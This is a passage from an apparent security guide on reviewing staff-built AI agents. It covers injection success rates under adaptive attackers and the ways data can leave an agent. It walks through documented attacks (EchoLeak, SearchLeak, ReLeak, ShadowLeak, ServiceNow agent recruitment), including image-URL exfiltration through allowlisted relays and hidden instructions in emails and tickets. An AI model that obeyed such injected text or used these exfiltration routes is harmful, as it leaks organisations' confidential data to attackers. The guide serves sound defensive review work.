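Models and filters have improved since the 2025 result, but agents can still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps revising the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that read web pages, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise each attack, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%. On 284 tasks, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents.

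Success depended on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer worked 41% of the time, while those that had to change something in an application worked 8% of the time. The lower rate is less reassuring for the purchasing agent than for a chat assistant, because the purchasing agent emails its answers to whoever wrote in.

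Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much test results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each, then repeated the test with a stronger version that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports the results with and without its own filters, which inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them.

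| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Tasks broken at least once, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The Opus 5 rows use the same model and tasks, and differ only in how strong the attacker is. The filter cut successful attempts by about four-fifths even against the stronger attacker. But with 200 attempts available, that attacker still succeeded at least once on every task.

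The Fable 5.1 rows are more encouraging than they look. A safety classifier passed many of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all of the stronger attacker's successes were on those requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier didn't pick requests at random, so the two groups may not be comparable, but the result is still a sign of progress. Because of this rerouting, the model named in an agent's settings may not be the one that reads a given email.

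### The vendors' case

Vendors argue that better-trained models and filters together now make a successful injection rare, and Anthropic's test results support this. On a set of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time and that 15 attempts produced at least one success 1.0% of the time. In scenarios where the agent used tools, as the purchasing agent does, the rate of at least one success in 15 attempts was 0.0%. These tests did not include the filters. In a separate browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios.

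OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan's attacks had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker trained on the same tasks used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but they apply less well to the purchasing agent. It replies to each supplier's email, which shows an attacker what the last attempt achieved, and nobody monitors the exchange.

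The low figures aren't forecasts either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its test environments and don't measure the probability of a breach in real use. The Gray Swan attacks come from earlier competitions, and Anthropic developed its browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so neither test includes attacks that were revised after being tried on the new model.

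The figures also depend on how the test is run and scored. The Decoder reported Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, but the later system card gives 4.8%, having added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and counted answers from fallback models. The average success rate in *INFUSE* was 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when they were scored by fixed rules.

A newer model is not always more resistant to injections. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking them. The researchers complained that Anthropic disclosed this quietly, under a reassuring headline.

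### What a 1% failure rate adds up to

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An email costs almost nothing to send, so someone who wants to win a contract could easily send 300.

Attempts aren't really independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack can be worded in 100 ways and the filter always misses exactly one of them. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because the filter gives the same result every time. An attacker who tries all 100 wordings is certain to succeed. The formula gives 63% for both attackers, because the filter's rating is 99% in both cases.

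Both errors appear in real tests. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others and stayed hard across attempts.

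In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the formula is too high for one agent and too low for three others:

| Agent | Success of the original attack | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 adapted attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

The original attacks succeeded only a quarter as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5, so anyone choosing a model on those results alone would have preferred GPT-5.5. Once the attacker adapted, GPT-5.5 failed twice as often as Sonnet 5.

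A defence can also hold for a long time and then fail completely. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round attack campaigns in which the strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing. A tester who stopped at round 200 would have given them a perfect score. The attackers typed directly to the model instead of hiding text in a document, so the number of rounds may not carry over to an email agent, but a short test could still miss a late failure.

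The formula generally overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps resending the same message, and it can badly understate the danger from one who learns from each failure. It also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If someone reads the filter's alerts and blocks the sender after the second one, the attacker may never reach the hundredth attempt. A filter is therefore considerably more useful when someone reads its alerts than when it only writes to a log.

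### What a reviewer may assume

If an agent reads any outside text, the reviewer should assume that an outsider can at some point get it to follow an instruction, and judge the agent by what it could then do. The next malicious email will probably fail against the best current models, but the reviewer can't measure how often such attacks succeed against a particular agent. That rate can also change without anyone touching the agent's settings, for example when the vendor replaces the model. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 results on 1 September 2026 and had replaced the model by 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

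A resistant model and a filter that blocks are still good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks, and the review should record the agent's model and filter setting. But an entry comes off the list only when the agent stops reading that text or outsiders can no longer choose the words in it. The analyst could take web pages off the list by removing the agent's web tool, but suppliers' emails have to stay because the agent's job is to answer them.

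## Finding every way data can leave

A builder chooses tools for what they let the agent do, such as answering mail or looking things up on the web. A reviewer has to check what each tool sends out, and to whom. Even tools that only read send something out, because the agent has to make a request to get anything back, and the model writes part of that request.

The reviewer can list every value the model fills in, such as a recipient, web address, search phrase or file name, and trace where each one ends up. A value is an exit for data if it reaches someone outside the organisation or a computer they control. The list also includes the agent's chat answers, because the chat window may act on their contents.

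### Declared, undeclared and delayed exits

A *declared exit* is a tool the builder added to send something out. An *undeclared exit* comes with a feature the builder wanted for another purpose. A *delayed exit* is a place inside the organisation where the agent can write and an outsider can read later.

| Kind | Exit | What opens it | Why a builder overlooks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared | Email | A connector with a send or reply action | The builder pictures the intended reply |
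| Declared | Posting to a web address | An action that makes web requests, or a custom connector | It looks like plumbing between two systems |
| Declared | Writing to a partner's system | A connector to that system | It looks like updating a record |
| Undeclared | Images and links in answers | Usually no setting; the chat window displays them | The builder sees only an answer |
| Undeclared | Search queries | The web search setting | Searching feels like reading |
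| Undeclared | Fetched addresses | A tool that opens web pages | So does opening a page |
| Undeclared | Shared files | A connector that creates files or sharing links | Saving a file feels internal |
| Undeclared | Code the agent runs | The code interpreter setting | The builder wanted sums and charts |
| Delayed | Folders and sites with guests | A connector that writes files, plus the guest list | Somebody else manages the guests |
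| Delayed | Records shown on a portal | A connector that updates a table | The portal belongs to another team |
| Delayed | Saved memory | A memory feature, or a notes file the agent rereads | It looks like part of the agent |

Builders know that email leaves the company, but they may not notice how much of each message the model controls. If the email action lets the model fill in the recipient, the CC line and the attachments, the agent can send any file it can read to any address. An action that can only reply to the sender is much more limited. However, the thief was the sender in the theft of the bids described in the first section, so this limit wouldn't have prevented it.

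Fetching a web page, like loading an image, can send data out in the address. If an agent opens a supplier's site to check a delivery date, the supplier's server normally logs the requested address. An injected instruction could get the model to add a rival's price to the end of that address, and the price would then be in the log even if no such page existed. The previous section listed the web tool as an entry for outside text, but it is also an exit for data, so it supplies two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta.

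Search queries are a weaker exit for data. When an agent searches the web, the search company receives the query, so any data in it has left the organisation. But a supplier who wants a rival's price can't normally read what other people type into a search engine. If the agent uses a particular website's search box, however, whoever runs that site can see the queries.

Whether images and links can leak data depends on where people use the agent. The makers of each chat window decide which images it will load, so an agent published both in Teams and on a public website may let data leak through images in one place but not the other. The reviewer should test each place separately. A harmless test is to have the agent include an image from a server the company controls, then check whether that server receives a request.

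Delayed exits are harder to find because the agent's settings don't show who can read the place where the agent writes, and that list of people can change after the review. An agent might save its summaries in a project folder that only employees can open. Six months later, a project manager invites a supplier to the folder as a guest, for good reasons, and the supplier can read every summary. Data can leave the same way if a supplier portal displays a notes column from an internal table that the agent updates.

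Saved memory can leak data without any change of permissions. If the agent stores a detail from one supplier's message and rereads its notes while answering another supplier, the detail can end up in that reply. A second agent can also leak data if it reads a folder where the first one writes and then sends email. To find these delayed exits, the reviewer should list every place the agent can write and check which guests, portals, automatic copy jobs and other agents read from each.

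### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

Some ways for data to leave don't appear on any settings screen. Researchers have found several in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Outlook, Word and its other office programs. These were flaws in the product itself and did not result from settings that a builder had chosen. They matter to a reviewer because staff-built agents run on software from the same vendors and have similar features.

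The researchers who found these flaws published their own accounts. Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) described the work of Aim Labs, now Cato AI Labs. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) came out a year later, and on 3 December Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three more attacks. Cato and Varonis both sell security products, but Microsoft fixed every flaw in the table, so the flaws' existence isn't in doubt. The CVE numbers identify each flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

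| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE number | 2025-32711 | 2026-42824 | 2026-124115, 2026-124132, 2026-78501 |
| Entry | An email from any sender | A link to a Microsoft site, with instructions in the address | An email, even if nobody opened it |
| Data reached | Anything in Copilot's context, including mail, files and earlier chat | Mail, calendar and indexed files | Whatever the user was entitled to open |
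| Exit | An image address, relayed by Microsoft Teams | An image address, relayed by Bing | An image address relayed by Bing; links in saved documents; the code interpreter |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Clicked once | Asked Copilot an ordinary question |
| Fix, on Microsoft's side | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
| Real attacks | None, according to Microsoft | None, according to Microsoft | None known to Cato |

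EchoLeak and ReLeak are called "zero-click" attacks because the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or follow a link. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question as usual, and Copilot found the email while looking for material to answer it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send emails on its own, which would have been the obvious way to get data out. The researchers at Aim Labs extracted the data through Copilot's answer instead. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them. A user would still have had to click such a link, so the researchers used an image, which the browser requests automatically.

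The remaining safeguard was the Copilot page's *allowlist*, a list of sites from which the browser would load images. The list did not include an attacker's server, but it did include Microsoft's own services, and one of these, part of Teams, would fetch any address it was given. The employee's browser contacted Teams, as the allowlist permitted, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen text. The researchers had first found a similar service in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation.

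Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything.

The allowlist that Ravia printed had nearly 30 different entries, including Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A year later, the SearchLeak attack used Bing as its relay. The attack began when an employee clicked a link to Copilot's search page. The link contained what looked like a search phrase, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot searched the employee's mail and put the result into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only when the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The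 request went to Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address to analyse the picture.

Varonis says each of the three weaknesses might seem manageable alone. Without the relay through Bing, for example, the allowlist would have blocked the image. Microsoft says in its official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it.

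ReLeak used Bing again. Cato reported its three findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, less than three months after the SearchLeak advisory, and one of them was another image address that Bing's servers passed on. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) dates that fix to 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato's report. Closing one route through a relay can evidently leave others open. When a vendor says it has "patched" an exit, a reviewer should assume that the fix covers only the chain of steps that somebody reported.

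The other two ReLeak exits used features added to Copilot for ordinary work. In one attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers then sent the data out while processing the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). An employee who watched the whole conversation would have seen only that Copilot created a file.

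The third exit was the code interpreter, an isolated environment where Copilot runs small programs to calculate or draw charts. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves such environments. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. After a review, Microsoft raised the flaw's severity score from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10. Agents built in Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them. A reviewer who had read the documentation in August would reasonably have left the code interpreter off the list of exits.

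Severity scores are a poor guide to which leak routes deserve attention. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). SearchLeak got only 6.5, although Microsoft also rated it "Critical". The scoring formula deducts points when a user has to click something, but that requirement may offer little protection in a company with thousands of employees.

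The lack of known attacks using EchoLeak and SearchLeak is some evidence that none happened, because Microsoft runs the servers that relayed the data and is in the best position to check. It is weaker evidence for ReLeak, because the statement that no attacks are known comes from Cato, which can't search Microsoft's logs. Such ways for data to leave may also be getting easier to find. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, and an attacker could do the same.

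A reviewer can't find unknown flaws in a vendor's product by reading an agent's settings, and shouldn't claim to have done so. The review can list the features where such flaws might appear, which in a staff-built agent are any that display images, save files, fetch URLs or run code. Turning off a feature the agent doesn't need removes that way for data to leave, along with any flaw in it. The list can go out of date, because when the vendor adds a feature and switches it on by default, the agent may gain a new way to leak data even though its builder hasn't changed anything.

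### How much data fits through an exit

A web address can hold about a page of text, though a reviewer may be tempted to accept the exit because an address seems too small to matter. Programmers often keep addresses under about 2,000 characters because some older software rejects longer ones. English words average about six characters including the space, so 2,000 characters hold roughly 330 words.

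For the purchasing agent, suppose a supplier's name and total bid price take 30 characters, and a complete bid is ten pages long.

| What leaves | Characters | Addresses needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A six-digit sign-in code | 6 | 1 |
| Names and prices from all 40 bids | 1,200 | 1 |
| One complete bid | 20,000 | 10 |
| All 40 complete bids | 800,000 | 400 |

The figures are approximate. Standard web address encoding turns each space into three characters, which makes ordinary text about a third longer, but a program can avoid this by replacing spaces with hyphens. Many systems also accept addresses well above 2,000 characters. But a model may make mistakes when it copies long passages, and an agent's file search may return only extracts. Getting all 40 bids out through addresses would be slow and easy to notice.

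A competitor hardly needs them, though, because the most valuable information in the folder is the price list, which fits in a single request. The model can also choose which data to send. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot picked out the most sensitive item in its context, so the attacker didn't have to know in advance what was there. SearchLeak's demonstration took only an email's title, which could contain a sign-in code.

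An agent can leak a number even if it can't send free text. Suppose it can only choose between two standard letters, and an attacker can make that choice depend on whether a rival's price is above a figure the attacker picks. Each letter can then halve the range of possible prices. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty letters are enough to find a price of up to a million euros to the nearest euro. Somebody would probably notice twenty unusual letters, and the model might get some of the comparisons wrong. But limiting the length of what an agent sends still protects long documents much better than it protects prices or passwords.

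### The purchasing agent's three exits

The analyst chose only one of the purchasing agent's three ways to send data out, the email reply. The other two came with features the analyst wanted for other reasons.

| Exit | Kind | Why it is there | When it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email replies | Declared | Suppliers expect answers | Whenever mail arrives |
| Web requests | Undeclared | The analyst wanted the agent to read suppliers' web pages | Whenever the agent runs |
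| Images or links in answers shown to staff | Undeclared | The chat window displays them | When one of 80 colleagues uses the chat |

If asked how data could leave, the analyst would have honestly answered "by email". A reviewer who accepted that answer would concentrate on the replies, perhaps by having a colleague approve each one before it goes out. But after reading a supplier's message, the agent could still search the bids and send the prices to the supplier by putting them in the address of a page it requests from the supplier's site. The colleague would see only a polite and correct reply about the tender's closing date.

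Data can leave through an image even if no new email arrives on the day of the theft. Suppose a supplier's message from March contains hidden instructions and is still in the old mail that the agent can search. In June, a colleague asks about that supplier in chat. The agent finds the message, follows the instructions and puts an image in its answer, and the colleague's browser requests the image. This is close to what happened in EchoLeak. Whether it would work depends on which images the chat window loads. The analyst can't tell that from the settings, so the reviewer has to test it.

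As built, the agent has no delayed exit, because it has no tool for writing to files or to the supplier table. A small improvement could create one. Suppose the analyst lets the agent record a note about each conversation in the supplier table, and another team's portal shows suppliers their own row. An injected instruction could then make the agent write a rival's price in the notes column of a supplier's row, where the supplier could read it later. The supplier table, already an entry for outside text, would become an exit too.

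### Whether network monitoring would catch the leak

Many companies inspect the traffic that leaves their network, so a security team may reasonably expect to notice confidential data going to an unknown server. This can work for the purchasing agent's email replies, which pass through the company's mail system. A rule there can search for the word "bid" or for a label on the attached file, but it is less likely to recognise a price in an ordinary sentence.

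The agent's web requests, however, don't pass through the company's firewall, because the agent runs in Microsoft's cloud and its requests go from Microsoft's servers to the supplier's. The same was true of ShadowLeak, an attack researchers carried out on another product. A hidden instruction in an email got ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which was connected to a Gmail account, to visit a web address containing data from the inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's side, so it could be missing from both the user's browser and the company's records of its own devices. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time they repeated it.

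Two of ReLeak's routes for leaking data also ran on Microsoft's side. The background file processing happened after the employee had stopped using Copilot, and the code interpreter contacted the outside server itself, so a monitoring program on the employee's laptop would have had nothing to inspect in either case.

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser did send a request, but it went to Teams or Bing. A tool that judges traffic by its destination would have let it through, since a company that uses Microsoft's office programs can hardly block Microsoft. The Next Web observes that the malicious link that started SearchLeak was also on a genuine microsoft.com domain, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it.

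A tool that decrypts traffic and records complete addresses had a better chance of catching the theft, because the stolen text was in the address that the browser sent to Bing, but somebody would have had to look for it there. Varonis advises companies to search for Copilot links containing hidden instructions, and to treat any allowed site that fetches addresses for its users as a possible exit. This advice is useful against a known pattern, but it helps less when the instructions arrive in stages, as they did in Reprompt, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The first link in that attack revealed little because the attacker's server supplied the later instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that, as a result, tools on the user's side could not detect the theft.

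The company can therefore expect monitoring to catch some leaks, mainly those through exits it already knows about. If a builder or a security team relies on monitoring, the reviewer can ask for a test. The tester puts an invented phrase in a file the agent can read, then has the agent send it once through each exit to a mailbox or server the company controls. The purchasing agent would make three attempts: an email reply, a web request and an image in chat. If the phrase arrives and nobody receives an alert, the monitoring doesn't cover that exit.

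## Why approving each part does not approve the whole

A reviewer now has three lists for the purchasing agent: the files its account can open, the outside text it reads, and the ways data can leave. Somebody at the company may well have approved every item on all three. The argument that these approvals don't amount to approving the agent has four steps:

1. A reviewer judges each connector by what it does alone.
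2. The model can pass anything it has read to any tool it can call.
3. Whether a connector can leak data therefore depends on what else the agent reads.
4. No review of a single connector covers that, so every review can be correct and the agent can still leak.

Ordinary office software doesn't satisfy the second premise. Suppose the analyst had ordered a conventional program that looks up an invoice number in a table and puts the payment date into a standard letter. A reviewer could read the program and see that nothing from the bid files reaches the letter. In an agent, the model picks the tools and fills in their inputs while it runs, so the sequence can differ between two runs of a similar request (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026, *ChainFuzzer*), and the reviewer has no fixed sequence to check.

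Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately could have found at most 63. Their program was built to search for chains of tools, which may inflate that percentage. It also looks for flaws such as running an attacker's commands, and many staff-built agents have no tool that can run commands.

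In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted the public Model Context Protocol tools that could read outside text, read private data or send data over the network, the three capabilities needed for a data leak. They assumed that every component was secure in isolation. Only 1,062 of 12,230 tools (8.7%) had any of these capabilities, but they were spread over 370 of the 1,360 servers (27.2%). The low share of tools isn't very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one of each kind in the same agent.

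### A graph of the agent

A graph of the agent has one node for the model and one for each data source, each entry for outside text and each exit. Arrows run from every data source and entry to the model, and from the model to every exit. The agent has an exfiltration path when private data can reach an exit and outside text can influence the call to that exit. Influence includes affecting whether the agent makes the call and what it puts in it.

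Every combination of one data source, one entry and one exit is a possible path. An agent with *d* data sources, *u* entries and *e* exits has *d* × *u* × *e* possible paths, and each new exit adds *d* × *u* more.

Suppose an early version of the purchasing agent can search a folder of price estimates and a table of budgets, both written only by employees. It also reads emails and attachments, and it can send data out only by replying to emails. The analyst then asks for a web tool so the agent can check suppliers' pages.

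| | Data sources | Entries | Exits | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Counting the web tool as an exit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Counting it as an entry too | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The reviewer receives a request to approve one tool that reads public web pages. The request sounds harmless, but approving it adds eight combinations to the existing four. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. An agent with ten data sources, ten entries and ten exits has 30 items to approve and 1,000 combinations.

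The count gives the number of routes to consider. Many may be harmless, for example because the data source holds nothing secret or the exit sends only a fixed message to a fixed address at a fixed time, but an attacker needs only one that works.

Every agent that looks something up and sends an answer has a route from data to an exit, so tracing those routes isn't enough to identify the danger. The danger also requires outside text, so it depends on several conditions holding at once. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point with a three-node example in which two abilities, each safe alone, together produce a forbidden result. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and has a provisional patent on a method for such checks.

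Checking connectors in pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because the lethal trifecta has three parts. Take the early version of the purchasing agent and leave out one part at a time:

- If it reads mail and searches the estimates but can't send anything, the estimates stay inside.
- If it reads mail and replies but can't search the estimates, it has nothing worth stealing.
- If it searches the estimates and sends emails but reads no outside text, no outsider can steer it.

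Any two of the three parts pass together, but an agent with all three fails. A rule that bans pairs could stop this agent only by banning a pair that is harmless by itself.

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. A builder therefore needs a new review for leaks after adding a tool to an approved agent, but not after removing one. This applies only to abilities, so removing other parts of the agent, such as a filter or an approval step, can still open a path for data to leak.

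Some security tools already check agents this way. Invariant Labs, a research division of the security company Snyk, released a preview of "toxic flow analysis" in its scanner for Model Context Protocol tools. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes the technique as examining an agent system's flow graph for unsafe data paths, and calls it promising but still at an early stage.

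### An early rule about combinations

Computer security had a rule about combinations long before AI agents. The Bell-LaPadula model, from the 1970s, gives every file and running program a level of secrecy, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) summarises the model's two rules as "read down" and "write up". A program may read only from its own level or below, and write only to its own level or above.

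Under the second rule, a program cleared to read secret files can't write to an unclassified one, whatever the program's purpose. A program with the right clearance may read a secret file, and an unclassified program may write to a public noticeboard, but no program may do both.

The rule's designers worried about Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly passing their user's data to an accomplice. Inspecting a program may not reveal whether it is one, so they wanted a system that stays secure even when some of its programs are malicious. Reviewers of staff-built agents face a similar problem, because an agent may do its job properly for months, then behave like a Trojan horse when it receives a malicious email.

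The rule would have prevented the theft of the bids, but it would also have made the purchasing agent useless. An agent cleared to read confidential bids could write only to places at least as confidential, so it couldn't email a supplier, even to say when a tender closes.

A file server has to read and write files at every security level, so the Bell-LaPadula model lets administrators exempt such programs from its rules as "trusted". The model has no standard rule for deciding whether a program deserves that trust. Researchers needed a property they could check in a program that handles both secret and public data.

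### Noninterference and McCullough's result

The best-known such property is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for systems whose outputs depend entirely on their inputs. Suppose a system receives secret and public inputs, and an outsider sees only the public inputs and outputs. The system satisfies noninterference if removing all the secret inputs would leave its public outputs unchanged, so the outsider learns nothing about the secret inputs.

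In many systems, the same inputs can produce different behavior, for example because several programs run at once. For these systems, researchers used a related property called *deducibility security*, which requires that nothing the outsider sees lets them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

Two systems that each have this property may not be secure when connected, as Daryl McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Brackin and colleagues, who include McCullough, give the counterexample in full.

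System A receives secret messages and also sends secret messages of its own at any time. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far is odd or even. An outsider learns nothing about the secret inputs from this. If the total is odd, A may have received an odd number of messages and sent an even number, or the reverse.

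System B works the same way, except that it waits for a "stop" signal instead of sending one. It is also secure by itself.

When the two systems are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and A also sends its "stop" to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts, so if no secret messages come from outside, the counts are equal and the announcements agree.

| What happens before "stop" | A's count | B's count | Public announcements |
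| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B exchange five secret messages | 5 | 5 | Odd, odd |
| The same, and A receives one secret message from outside | 6 | 5 | Even, odd |

If the announcements differ, an outsider knows that at least one secret message came from outside the two systems. Neither system could reveal this alone, because its extra messages hid the inputs. Once the systems are connected, the extra messages no longer hide the inputs, because each system also counts the other's. A single leak like this may be minor, but Brackin and colleagues warn that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

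McCullough proposed a stronger property, *restrictiveness*. When restrictive systems are connected, the combined system is also restrictive, as *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes. Restrictiveness requires a system to respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input arrived just before it. System B fails this test because a secret message just before "stop" changes what B announces.

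Later work linked the problem to feedback, where something a system sends can come back to affect it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection if there is no feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a wider family of properties generally survives when systems are connected in one-way chains, but usually not when they are connected in loops.

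Agents contain many loops. The model reads the result of one tool call before it writes the next, and a supplier can read the agent's reply before writing another email. Part-by-part approval is also harder to justify for an agent than for McCullough's systems. Each of those systems had a proven security property, and the combination still failed. The purchasing agent's file search has no such property, because its purpose is to return confidential text to any requester with the right account.

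### Paths across several agents

A company can fully review every agent and still miss a way for data to leak through two of them. Suppose a mail agent reads suppliers' emails and attachments and can reply, but has no private data. A budget agent searches three internal sources that only employees write, and can't send anything outside the company. Both agents read and write notes in a shared folder.

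| | Private data sources | Entries | Exits | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail agent | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Budget agent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, joined by the folder | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The table leaves the folder out when counting what each agent can do, as would a reviewer who considered it internal storage. A supplier's email can get the mail agent to save an instruction as a note in the folder. The budget agent reads the note during its next task, finds the budget for the contract and writes it in the folder. The mail agent then reads the folder and includes the figure in its reply. These steps may be days apart, and each agent's log shows only ordinary work with notes.

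The folder is dangerous because text can travel both ways between the budget agent and the mail agent. If the budget agent could read the folder but couldn't write anywhere that the mail agent reads, the budget couldn't reach the supplier through the mail agent. Brackin and colleagues consider this one-way arrangement safe even for a Trojan horse, as long as it can only "send up and receive down". The supplier's instruction could still make the budget agent give colleagues wrong answers.

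Shared folders are only one kind of link. Wu and colleagues list files, database records, search indexes and caches as places where one tool can leave something that another later picks up. A reviewer can draw the graph for several agents by giving each its own model node and adding an arrow wherever one agent writes something that another reads. If text can pass both ways between two agents, the reviewer should count their data sources, entries and exits together, as in the last row of the table.

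Agents can also be linked without any shared storage, because some platforms let them call on each other directly. AppOmni, a security company, tested this on Now Assist, the AI agent product of the service-desk company ServiceNow. An agent that can't finish a task by itself can recruit another agent to help. Three settings make this possible, and all of them were on by default:

- The language model must support the feature, as both of the available models did.
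- The agents must belong to the same team, and the platform automatically put agents published to the same chat channel in one team.
- Each agent must be "discoverable", which it became on publication.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a user who could open support tickets but couldn't read other people's. The user opened a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket, a routine task that needs little more than reading. The agent followed the hidden instructions and called a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them.

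The agents could open the confidential ticket because they ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send information outside the company.

The attacker in the main test already had an account, so the text came from an insider. If customers could also open tickets, it could come from outsiders. The test shows that a harmless-looking agent can gain another agent's powers without either builder connecting them. Publishing a new agent to a channel could therefore change what the agents already there can do, even if nobody has edited them since their review.

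ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025), which reported the findings in November, quotes Costello as saying that "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the warning, because it announced a product to protect Now Assist agents the same month (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow supported the main finding by confirming that agents are supposed to recruit each other this way.

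AppOmni recommends splitting agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs. This removes arrows between agents in the graph. Agents on the same team can still combine their powers, so the reviewer has to assess each team as a whole.

### When part-by-part review can work

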